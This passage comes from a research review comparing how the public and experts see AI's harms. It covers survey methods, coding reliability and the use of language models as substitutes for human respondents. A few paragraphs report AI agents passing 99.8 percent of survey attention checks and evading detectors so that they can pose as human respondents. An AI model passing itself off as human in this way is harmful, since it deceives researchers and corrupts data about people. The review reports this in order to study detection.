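| Finding fun places nearby | It gives out a real person's address and phone number | Lost productivity (8) | Disclosure of private information (10) |
| Planning a long weekend | It knows the user has not travelled for months, though the user has not mentioned this recently | Lost productivity (18) | No notice of, or control over, how it uses personal data (7) |
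| Writing descriptions of characters | It produces racist stereotypes | Loss of copyright or similar rights (9) | Stereotyping (6) |
| Proofreading an article about a female chief executive | It changes her pronouns to male ones | Trouble at work (7) | Stereotyping (6) |

Li and colleagues write that participants tended to name the same consequences in both formats. That holds for about half of the scenarios, including the one about property lines, but for none of the five about how companies collect data or about biases in that data. In those five, no answer was common in both groups.

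Nearly all participants who planned a weekend without a hint worried about useless suggestions. Among those who read what the chatbot had done, about a third saw a problem with their personal data. Participants could understand this kind of failure, but somebody had to point it out first. They were randomly assigned to a format, so differences in how cautious they were are unlikely to explain the result, although groups of 20 are small.

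Participants generally rated failures in how people use AI as more likely than other types, even though these were not the failures they named most often. For example, everyone who read about students getting a chatbot to write their essays thought this was very likely to happen in real life.

When Li and colleagues' participants explained their opinion of AI's impact, 11.6 percent mentioned environmental harm, nearly as many as mentioned job losses (12.8 percent). This seems to contradict the earlier studies, in which people hardly ever brought up the environment. The researchers suggest that news coverage has made people more aware of the subject. But the preceding question, which asked about AI's impact "on you, people around you, society, and the environment", could easily have reminded them of it, as the templates seem to have done for Johnson and Heidari's students. The scenarios don't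 help resolve this, because Li and colleagues left out the failure type that covers AI's demand for resources.

### How negative the public and practitioners are

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners (academics and people in industry who work on AI) the same questions, so the two groups can be compared directly. Eighty-three percent of the public thought AI's present impact on society was negative, compared with 46 percent of practitioners. When asked about AI's impact in about ten years, 77 percent of the public and 51 percent of practitioners expected it to be negative, which narrowed the gap from 37 points to 26.

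The public and the practitioners mostly agreed about where AI does harm, and both named the reliability of information most often. They disagreed more about the benefits. 56 percent of the public, but only 21 percent of practitioners, said that AI brought no overall benefit to any of the areas on the form. Practitioners were two to four times as likely to see benefits in research, healthcare, education, entertainment and creative work. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how much good people think AI does, which a form that listed only harms would not have shown.

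These percentages come from a sample that does not represent the population of any country. Loakman and Lin recruited respondents through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and a website for exchanging survey responses. Most of them lived in Europe, and more than half were born between 1981 and 1996. Thirty percent of the "public" worked in technology outside AI, although their answers did not differ significantly from other people's. People with strong feelings about AI may also have been more willing to take the survey.

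A larger American survey from 2025 has a much better sample of the public. Pew Research Center's *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* draws on answers from 5,410 adults, whom Pew recruited by randomly sampling home addresses. According to Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*, Pew found its 1,013 experts among people who had written papers for or spoken at AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. The experts included people who worked on the business, social and ethical sides of AI.

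| Pew's question | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Worried that the US will not go far enough in regulating AI | 58% | 56% |

The experts Pew surveyed were clearly more optimistic about AI than the public, but just as worried about weak regulation. The Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* notes that both groups doubted AI would be good for news and elections. So people who expect AI to do good overall can still share specific fears with people who don't.

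Pew's experts were also more optimistic than Loakman and Lin's practitioners, only 33 percent of whom expected a positive impact in the longer term. The two surveys differed in country, wording and time horizon, so the 23-point difference has no single explanation. But it is more than half the gap Pew found between experts and the public, so neither sample can be assumed to represent experts in general.

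### What a panel of risk experts ranks highest

A different choice of experts produces much more pessimistic results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 people who work on AI risks. The researchers, several of whom had also built the MIT repository, asked the panel to rate its 24 subdomains.

For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts could revise their answers in two further rounds, in October and November 2025. The table shows the five risks they rated most severe, assuming governments and organisations do nothing new about them.

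| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Average estimated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Races between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, so the order matters little. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Even assuming that governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts put the chance at more than 5 percent for every risk.

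Panel members needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited some members and found others through colleagues' recommendations or a public self-nomination form. The members came from 37 countries, but 79 percent were from Europe or North America, and 68 percent were men. Nearly half worked at universities and only 4 percent at leading AI companies.

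Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who don't. Subject specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes a higher probability than people with a good forecasting record do. The number of judges also varied by risk, with 163 members claiming expertise in AI's lack of transparency but only 34 in environmental harm.

The panel's priorities also changed with the question. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by concentration of power with 23.5 percent. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came eighth on this question but only twentieth in the severity ratings. Whether experts appear to neglect emotional dependence therefore depends on which of the two results is cited.

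The severity scale may have lowered the severity ratings for overreliance. It described ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democracy, but had no category for loneliness, grief or fading skills. An expert who expected millions of people to become a little lonelier had no obvious way to record that. Saeri and colleagues do not offer this explanation, but they say some risks were easier to picture on the scale than others.

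Fixed answers can restrict experts as much as they restrict the public. For example, the survey's scale did not allow for harm to AI systems themselves, so experts who rated the repository's entry on AI welfare had to adapt the column on human rights. Many found this difficult, and the researchers left the results out of their main charts.

### Where the priorities diverge

The panel's ranking differs sharply from what people say about their own experience. The experts put concentration of power near the top on both questions, but the taxonomy built from Reddit posts did not include it. They also ranked races between AI developers among the most severe risks, a subject the Reddit taxonomy covered only loosely. Users seldom see these races, though they may be affected by the results.

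In a more direct comparison, the research centre Imagining the Digital Future asked a representative sample of US adults and a group of technology experts from around the world how AI would affect various areas of life by 2040. The percentages are for people who expected more harm than good.

| Area | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 66% | 79% |
| Jobs | 55% | 43% |
| Politics and elections | 51% | 67% |
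| Relationships with others | 46% | 46% |
| Basic human rights | 41% | 54% |
| Civility in society | 40% | 52% |
| Inequality of wealth | 37% | 70% |
| Warfare | Not asked | 61% |

Both groups ranked privacy first. The public ranked jobs second and inequality seventh, while the experts ranked inequality second and jobs eighth. These rankings are partly compatible. If AI replaces workers and its owners keep the savings, a worker will probably describe the change as a lost job and an economist as greater inequality. A person can also expect plenty of jobs but fear that the gains will go to a few people.

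The experts were more pessimistic than the public in most of these areas, the opposite of what Pew found. These experts were not a scientific sample, so the percentages describe only those who replied. The public's form did not include warfare, the experts' fourth-highest concern, so its absence from the public's top concerns is not evidence that ordinary people are unconcerned about AI in war.

The public and experts sound more alike when they can use their own words. In *Reflection of its Creators*, Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts for the US standards institute NIST. Both groups repeatedly discussed what distinguishes humans from machines and the ethics of the people who make and use AI, and they expressed similar views in slightly different terms.

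That result further weakens Kieslich and colleagues' claim that lay writers went beyond expert assessments by asking which activities should remain human. An open question might have been enough to get experts to raise this too. But the interviews were about how people see AI, not about listing its impacts, so they cannot show how many of the public's concerns experts would have named.

The public and experts also agree about who should act. When Li and colleagues asked who should deal with AI's potential harms, 48.9 percent of participants named governments and regulators and 46.7 percent named AI companies. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave the main responsibility to the same two groups. They also judged that users and other members of the public were the most exposed to nearly every risk, but the study did not check this judgment with the public.

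### Why a gap does not show who is right

A rating of AI's overall impact combines a forecast with a judgment about what matters. Suppose everybody agrees that a chatbot will put 50 call-centre workers out of work and save 100,000 customers ten minutes a year each, or about 17,000 hours in total. One person may still judge the overall impact to be negative and another positive, and better information would not resolve their disagreement.

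Experts and the public may also have different interests. Loakman and Lin asked whether companies should be able to train AI on publicly available material without explicit consent. Thirty-one percent of practitioners were in favour, compared with 4 percent of the public. The researchers point out that practitioners may benefit from easier access to data, while many other people fear that AI will replace them. Each side's arguments are worth examining closely because of these interests, but having an interest doesn't make either side wrong.

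Differences in knowledge explain some of the remaining gap between the public and experts. In a British survey of 3,513 adults, described in Communications of the ACM, 61 percent had heard of large language models such as ChatGPT, but only 18 percent knew that AI might help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. People cannot be expected to rank the dangers of a use they have never heard of, so a survey that shows little public concern about automated benefit decisions is not evidence that those decisions are harmless.

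Ignorance explains only part of the gap, however. Communications of the ACM reports a survey in which AI researchers tended to assume that people distrust AI because they don't understand it, much as officials once explained opposition to GM crops. In the British survey, Black and Asian respondents were more concerned than others about facial recognition in policing. They had good reason to be, given the audit that found commercial systems least accurate for dark-skinned women. They could see that the software's mistakes might affect them without knowing how it worked.

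People's knowledge of their own circumstances is less helpful for questions about society as a whole. In another Pew survey, of 11,004 American adults, 62 percent expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next 20 years, but only 28 percent expected a major impact on themselves. Many respondents were therefore predicting effects on other people's jobs. They may be right, but they have no obvious advantage over an economist on that question, and they may all be relying on the same news reports.

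The Delphi panel's forecasts also need testing, which is possible to some extent. If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding one would be $0.9^{18}$, or about 15 percent. Five years without a catastrophe would then be evidence against the panel's estimates. But Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are probably linked, since one dangerous system could cause several kinds of harm. Five years without a catastrophe would then be more likely, and so would be weaker evidence that the experts had been too alarmed.

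Researchers could learn more from these comparisons by asking both groups separate questions about how likely an impact is, how many people it would affect, how bad it would be for each of them, and how much weight it deserves against other impacts. They could later check which group was closer on likelihood and numbers, and interview the people affected to help judge how bad the impact was. How much weight it deserves would remain a question of values, on which neither a forecasting record nor a computer science degree gives anyone the final say.

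## How asking without a framework can go wrong

Open elicitation doesn't give people a list of answers to choose from, but researchers still choose whom to ask, what to tell them, which answers to keep and how to sort them. A mistake at any of these steps can hide an impact that people noticed or make a familiar one look new.

### People the question never reaches

Many open studies recruit through online panels, whose members take surveys for money. Kieslich and colleagues recruited the writers of their chatbot stories from one such panel, Prolific, and accepted only fluent English speakers living in the United States. Of the 106 writers, 59 had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers acknowledge that they could not reach people with poor digital skills. They also cite surveys in which the people most exposed to AI's harms, such as those on low incomes, were the least likely to engage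 with the subject.

Suppose a benefits office replaces its interpreters with translation software. The applicants who speak little English know best what goes wrong, but an English-language panel will include almost none of them, however large it is.

Quotas solve only part of the problem. Mun and colleagues balanced their sample by ethnicity and age, but they recruited all the participants through Prolific, which favours people who are comfortable with technology. Panel members may also be unusually practised at surveys. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) questioned about 800 Prolific users for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, and 40 percent had taken seven or more surveys in the previous 24 hours, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

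Researchers who collect Reddit posts don't need to recruit participants, but their sample is still biased. Rowe and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

Kieslich and colleagues recommend face-to-face workshops with vulnerable groups, organised with non-profit organisations. This is probably the best way to discover impacts, because an organiser can look for people who deal with a system every day. However, workshops are slow, and their results cannot show how common a concern is because the partner organisation partly decides who comes. Researchers who also want to measure how common a concern is need a second, representative sample.

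### The briefing as a framework

Participants have to know what they are being asked about. Schneiders and colleagues found that experts and lay people might not mean the same thing by "AI" or "agent", and wondered whether a program made of simple if-then rules should count. Researchers therefore explain the technology first, but their explanation can suggest answers to participants.

The briefing in the chatbot study listed four limitations of chatbots: their text may be inaccurate, they handle sensitive personal information, their answers can be biased, and they may misunderstand what the user wants. Participants read this short expert list of harms just before writing their stories, and inaccuracy and privacy violations both appeared in what they wrote. The briefing also mentioned scheduling appointments and controlling smart homes, which were among the most common everyday uses in the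 stories. People might have thought of all these things without the briefing, but the study cannot show that they would have.

The briefing did not determine everything participants wrote. Most were less worried about faulty chatbots than about what people would lose by relying on them, such as skills, jobs and human contact. None of these losses was on the list, so they are better evidence of what participants could foresee for themselves. It is harder to know which concerns the briefing kept participants from raising. The promised bonus may also have influenced the stories, because the researchers would choose the best ones, which gave participants a reason to guess what academics would find original.

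The wording of a question can steer people just as much. Mun and colleagues heard far more about manipulation when they asked about misuse than when they asked about failure. They acknowledge that the wording, layout and order of their questions could have affected the answers, and recommend testing this.

For a familiar technology, researchers can ask participants about impacts both before and after briefing them. For an unfamiliar one, they can first describe what the system does and who runs it, and leave its known faults until after the first answer. They can also show the list of faults to a random half of the participants and compare the two groups' answers to measure how strongly the list steers people. Schneiders and colleagues sensibly recommend that researchers stay aware of their own biases, but this doesn't measure the list's effect.

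### Worries borrowed from the news

People's answers also reflect what they have recently read or watched. One writer in the chatbot study expected misinformation to get worse because fake news had been so widespread in recent US elections. This inference is reasonable, but people who draw it from the same coverage are not independent observers. Allaham and Diakopoulos point out that news outlets also have their own biases in which AI systems and impacts they cover.

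Kieslich and colleagues asked how often participants had followed news about AI in the past month. On average, participants had done so about once a week in the type of media they used most. People who followed more AI news were not detectably more or less likely to write about good or bad impacts.

This is only weak evidence that the news had little influence. The sample was small, and the analysis tested whether a story contained good or bad impacts, not which ones. It would have counted a fear of unemployment picked up from television and a worry about the writer's own church as the same thing, a bad impact.

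A worry that participants picked up elsewhere may still be correct, but researchers shouldn't count it as something the public discovered. They could ask participants whether they had experienced the impact, seen it happen to someone else, heard about it, or worked it out themselves. People do not always remember where an idea came from, so researchers should also search news published before the study for any impact they intend to call new.

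### Answers written by machines

To keep out AI-written stories, Kieslich and colleagues told participants not to use AI, disabled copying and pasting, and made everyone confirm that they had written the story themselves. They then ran the stories through GPTZero, a program that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text, and contacted the 16 people whose stories scored 80 percent or more. Of the 120 people who had written about the right subject, 14 withdrew without disputing the result.

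The fourteen may not all have used AI, because an honest person might rather withdraw than argue with a researcher. For example, if AI had written 12 of the 120 stories, and a detector caught ten of them but also flagged 5 percent of the human ones, about five of the 15 writers flagged would be honest.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured AI use more directly. In July and August 2025, they recorded keystrokes, pasting and browser tab switches as 250 paid participants took a survey about drones and privacy. They also review earlier estimates, including those by Veselovsky and colleagues and by Stafford and colleagues.

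| Setting | How researchers identified AI use | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, open survey questions (Zhang and colleagues) | People's own reports | 34% |
| Mechanical Turk, summarising a text (Veselovsky and colleagues) | Detection program and keystrokes | 33–46% |
| Focus groups (Stafford and colleagues) | Similar wording | About 21% |
| Prolific, the drone survey (Xu and Malkin) | Mainly browser records | Under 10% |
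| Mechanical Turk, the drone survey (Xu and Malkin) | Mainly browser records | Over 80% |

The two figures for Prolific are compatible because Zhang and colleagues asked whether people had ever used AI to help with open questions, while Xu and Malkin looked at a single survey. The figure for Mechanical Turk is alarming for anyone who wants to repeat Barnett and Diakopoulos's study of government algorithms, which recruited workers from the same site but collected their answers before ChatGPT existed. However, Xu and Malkin could not be certain who had used AI, and Mechanical Turk had problems with careless answers long before chatbots.

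Machine-written answers are especially damaging to a search for unusual impacts. Zhang and colleagues compared human answers from three studies that predated ChatGPT with answers generated by language models. The models' answers were more alike and more positive. If one person in fifty would notice an impact, a hundred people writing for themselves have an 87 percent chance of naming it at least once. That chance falls to 74 percent if 34 of them submit machine-written answers that never mention it, and to 33 percent if 80 do. Machine-written answers also make the impacts that models usually mention look more widely noticed than they are.

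### What detection can and cannot do

Precautions against participants using AI help to some extent. When Xu and Malkin asked one group of 50 Prolific members not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone had. But so few people used it when they weren't asked to avoid it that chance might explain the difference. Disabling copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the data. The researchers recommend recording keystrokes, with participants' knowledge, and asking simple open questions that people and language models tend to answer differently.

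Neither software nor people can reliably tell from the text alone whether AI wrote a survey response. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) warns that a detector's score is only a probability and cannot replace human judgement. But in one experiment that Xu and Malkin cite, human judges did only slightly better than chance. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) therefore recommends combining several kinds of check.

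AI agents, which can fill in a whole survey without help, are even harder to catch. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites an experiment by Westwood (2025) in which a fairly simple agent passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks, the questions meant to expose careless participants. Xu and Malkin found no agents among their participants in summer 2025. The three agents they tried themselves often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people, but someone determined to earn money from surveys could look for an agent that does neither.

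*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) compares three kinds of AI use. Its tests detected answers that AI had written entirely and some that it had revised, but they identified surveys completed by agents little better than chance. Looking for patterns across all of a participant's answers raised the average score for agents from 0.61 to 0.75. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random AI participant as more suspicious than a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5, and a detector that scores 0.75 still gets one pair in four wrong.

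Another possible check asks participants to read a number in a moving image. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) reports that 181 of 182 managers recruited through Prolific passed it, so the check should exclude few real people. But it cannot stop a real person from passing it and then pasting in a chatbot's answer.

Some people have their own ideas and use AI only to improve the writing, but Xu and Malkin note that researchers cannot tell these answers from ones invented entirely by AI. A strict ban on AI may therefore put off people who find writing difficult, whom online panels already reach poorly. Interviews in person or by telephone would let them speak instead, and would make it much harder to submit an AI-generated answer.

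### When the categories come back

After collecting the answers, researchers have to decide which ones mean the same thing. They usually check their coding by measuring how often two coders agree. Some agreement happens by chance, so many report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers the coders agree on, and $p_e$ is the share they would agree on by chance. Suppose two coders read 100 answers and each marks 30 as mentioning economic harm. If they chose at random, they would agree on about 58 answers. If they actually agree on 84, kappa is $(0.84-0.58)/(1-0.58)$, or about 0.62. Each coder has still found eight cases of economic harm that the other did not recognise, even though this kappa seems respectable.

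Mun and colleagues had GPT-4 sort most of the participants' answers, and compared its coding with their own for 78 participants. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.51 to 0.67 on the questions about harms and benefits, which they describe as moderate to substantial. Agreement was higher on the questions about which groups an application would affect, ranging from 0.77 to 0.87.

These figures are very weak evidence about rare impacts. An impact mentioned by 2 percent of participants would come up only once or twice among 78 people, and GPT-4 could miss it every time with almost no effect on kappa. Some answers apparently did not fit the researchers' categories, because the published results include an entry called "new code". It covers 4.4 percent of the answers about the benefits of not building an application, or about 13 people. An assessor looking for unfamiliar impacts should read those 13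 answers first. Mun and colleagues published all the responses, so anyone can read them.

The Reddit study had a different difficulty, because its model first had to identify which posts were about AI harm. Rowe and colleagues checked 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Of the accepted posts, 70 percent were relevant, as was one of the rejected posts. They report that the model found 97 percent of the relevant posts in the sample.

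The 97 percent figure does not apply to the full collection, where rejected posts greatly outnumbered accepted ones. If one in fifty of the roughly five million rejected posts was relevant, the model missed about 100,000 relevant posts. It kept about 400,000, so it would have found around 80 percent of them. One mistake in 50 posts is too little evidence for a precise estimate, but the true figure could easily be well below 97 percent.

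Rowe and colleagues also checked the category labels the model had given to 60 posts. Two researchers judged separately whether all, some or none of each post's labels were correct, and gave the same verdict on 72 percent of posts. After discussion, they accepted 89 percent of the labels. But they had seen the model's labels before giving their own answers, and accepting a plausible label is easier than choosing the same one independently.

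To reduce these errors, two people should code a random sample without seeing the model's labels, and researchers should report agreement separately for each category. Researchers should also check rare, rejected and unclassified answers more thoroughly than common ones. Misclassifying the only answer about religion removes an impact from the results, whereas miscounting complaints about job loss only changes a percentage.

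### Who decides what is new

The people who run an open study usually also decide whether it has found anything new. Kieslich and colleagues judged that questions about "humanness" went beyond earlier assessments, and two of Rowe's team compared their own taxonomy with the MIT repository. Both teams had reason to hope they would find new impacts, rather like the participants in Cratsley and Fast's experiments who judged a tool they had created.

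The choice of framework matters even more. The average framework in the MIT collection covers 8 of the repository's 24 subdomains. If a researcher compared a random subdomain with one typical framework, it would seem new two times out of three, even though experts had already written about it elsewhere. Checking three independently compiled frameworks would reduce this to about 30 percent of the time, and checking ten would reduce it to about 2 percent. Real frameworks are partly based on one another, so each additional one helps less than these figures suggest.

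Before collecting answers, researchers should name several expert frameworks and decide whether to compare headings or individual risks. Afterwards, they could mix the expert and public entries, remove any sign of who wrote them, and ask outside coders which ones match. They would still need to search the literature before calling an unmatched public entry new.

### Vivid is not the same as likely

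A detailed story can be convincing because its events follow naturally from one another, but each added event makes the whole story less likely. If a story needs five events, each with an 80 percent chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all five is 33 percent. Kieslich and colleagues accept that some of their participants' scenarios may be unrealistic, and see the stories as a guide to where assessors should look first.

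People outside the research team could judge plausibility instead. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, had 234 people rate stories that GPT-4 wrote about AI in the news. The average was 3.94 out of 5. Stories about work scored 4.17 and those about copyright 3.67, so even these two themes were only half a point apart. The ratings could help identify an absurd story, but they are too similar to show which of several believable impacts is most likely.

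Researchers would learn more by breaking a story into steps and asking people with relevant knowledge about each one. In the story about the Portuguese legal assistant that served rich clients better, a lawyer could say whether firms would share their documents, and an engineer could test whether training on those documents had the predicted effect. Researchers should keep the original story even if these checks suggest it is unlikely, because it can still describe a real problem.

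### What a structured form adds

If open questions have so many weaknesses, a good form might work better. Johnson and Heidari's classroom study provides some evidence for this. Official forms drew students' attention to impacts that none of them had named at first, but each form also steered them towards whatever it mentioned.

The forms also led half the students to choose a different value, such as fairness or safety, as the most urgent for their product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5, while their excitement fell slightly, from 4.11 to 3.94. Johnson and Heidari suspect that concern changed more because the questions on existing forms are mostly about bad impacts. Afterwards, more students proposed specific remedies, such as a way to check whether AI had generated a recording.

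Before and after using a form, students answered an open question that asked for only three issues, which makes the results harder to interpret. A student who wrote about deepfakes before completing the form and about stereotyping afterwards had not necessarily forgotten about deepfakes. The form may have changed which issues seemed most important without adding much to the issues the student could have listed.

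Students also noticed what the forms lacked. One wrote that Microsoft's form "doesn't address broader issues beyond privacy and non-discrimination". Another complained that the Canadian form did not make the team think about accessibility or about which groups the system might harm most. The Canadian government later added questions on accessibility, though nothing suggests that the complaint was the reason. Assessors could collect such criticisms by ending every form with a question about what it leaves out.

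Forms worked worst for the general-purpose video agent. Students said some questions assumed a specific use, and one pointed out that each industry might have its own problems, which the form could not capture. This is a good reason to combine a form with open questions to people in those industries.

Every team used a form, and Johnson and Heidari did not test whether the changes were statistically significant. A direct comparison would randomly assign people to answer an open question, complete a form, or do one and then the other. A fourth group would answer the open question twice, with a discussion in between, to show how much people add just by having more time to think. Everyone would need to list as many impacts as they could, and coders should not know which group an answer came from.

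### Starting from a system's biases

*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2026) offers a compromise in which lay people make the judgements but experts supply the categories. Its framework starts from five biases that can enter an AI system while people build, test or use it. These include representation bias, where the data leave out part of the population, and deployment bias, where people use a system for something it was not designed to do.

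The researchers first identify who has a stake in the system, then write a vignette, a short scenario that shows one of the biases in practice. To give an invented example, a hiring vignette might describe a program that rejects an applicant because it learned from the records of mostly younger workers. Human participants and a language model then use an existing expert taxonomy to judge which harms could follow. The results go into an ethical matrix, a table with a row for each affected group, a column for each bias, and the likely harms in the cells.

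Tantalaki and colleagues tried this method on hiring and disease diagnosis. People associated different harms with the same bias depending on the context, so a single list of consequences for each bias would have been misleading. The method also connects a harm to a decision that developers can change, such as which data to collect. With most open studies, someone else has to make that connection.

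ECHO is much less suitable for finding unfamiliar impacts. Participants cannot easily report a harm that is missing from the taxonomy, and the vignettes cover only harms that begin with a bias. A companion chatbot, for example, could work equally well for everyone and still cause grief when the company withdraws it. ECHO would be most useful after assessors have asked an open question and want to know how a particular fault might affect different people.

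### Language models as stand-ins for the public

Language models can suggest thousands of impacts at almost no cost, which makes them an appealing alternative to asking people. Barnett and colleagues tested how varied GPT-4's ideas were, using the ten themes and fifty types of impact that people had raised in the news study. They first gave GPT-4 only the themes and asked for ten stories about each.

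It repeated the same few ideas. Nine of its ten stories about well-being involved mental harm, and none involved physical harm. Only two of the ten stories about education were relevant. For nine of the ten themes, it missed at least one type of impact that people had raised.

When the researchers named each of the fifty types, GPT-4 wrote adequate stories about 39 of them. It often returned to fake news when asked about abstract problems such as accountability, and it failed to produce adequate stories about discrimination, possibly because the developer's content filters interfered. The list made GPT-4's stories much more varied, but people had thought of the types on it, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 could have thought of them itself.

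Allaham and Diakopoulos found similar gaps. They used 514 pairs of AI technology descriptions and impacts from news articles. They gave GPT-4 the descriptions and asked for one negative impact of each technology. They then compared its answers with the impacts in the articles and with answers from Mistral-7B, a much smaller model they had trained on other news reports of AI's impacts.

| Type of impact | News articles | GPT-4 | Small model trained on news |
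|---|---|---|---|
| Society, including misinformation | 42.0% | 26.7% | 41.8% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 9.9% |
| The economy | 9.9% | 24.5% | 13.9% |
| Governance of AI | 7.2% | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| Problems in recognising AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Safety of vehicles and other autonomous systems | 1.2% | 0% | 3.0% |

GPT-4's answers were individually good but covered a narrower range of impacts than the small model's. All of them described a negative impact, compared with 91 percent of the small model's, and the researchers considered nearly all of GPT-4's very plausible. Asking for a single impact probably contributed to the narrower range, because it encouraged GPT-4 to give the most obvious one each time. Training on news widened the small model's range but also made it depend on what journalists had chosen to cover.

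The models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, so some of these gaps may have closed. But even a better model has no personal experiences to report, such as a recent visit to a benefits office. It has probably also been trained on published lists of AI harms, so a match between its answers and an expert framework is poor evidence that the framework is complete.
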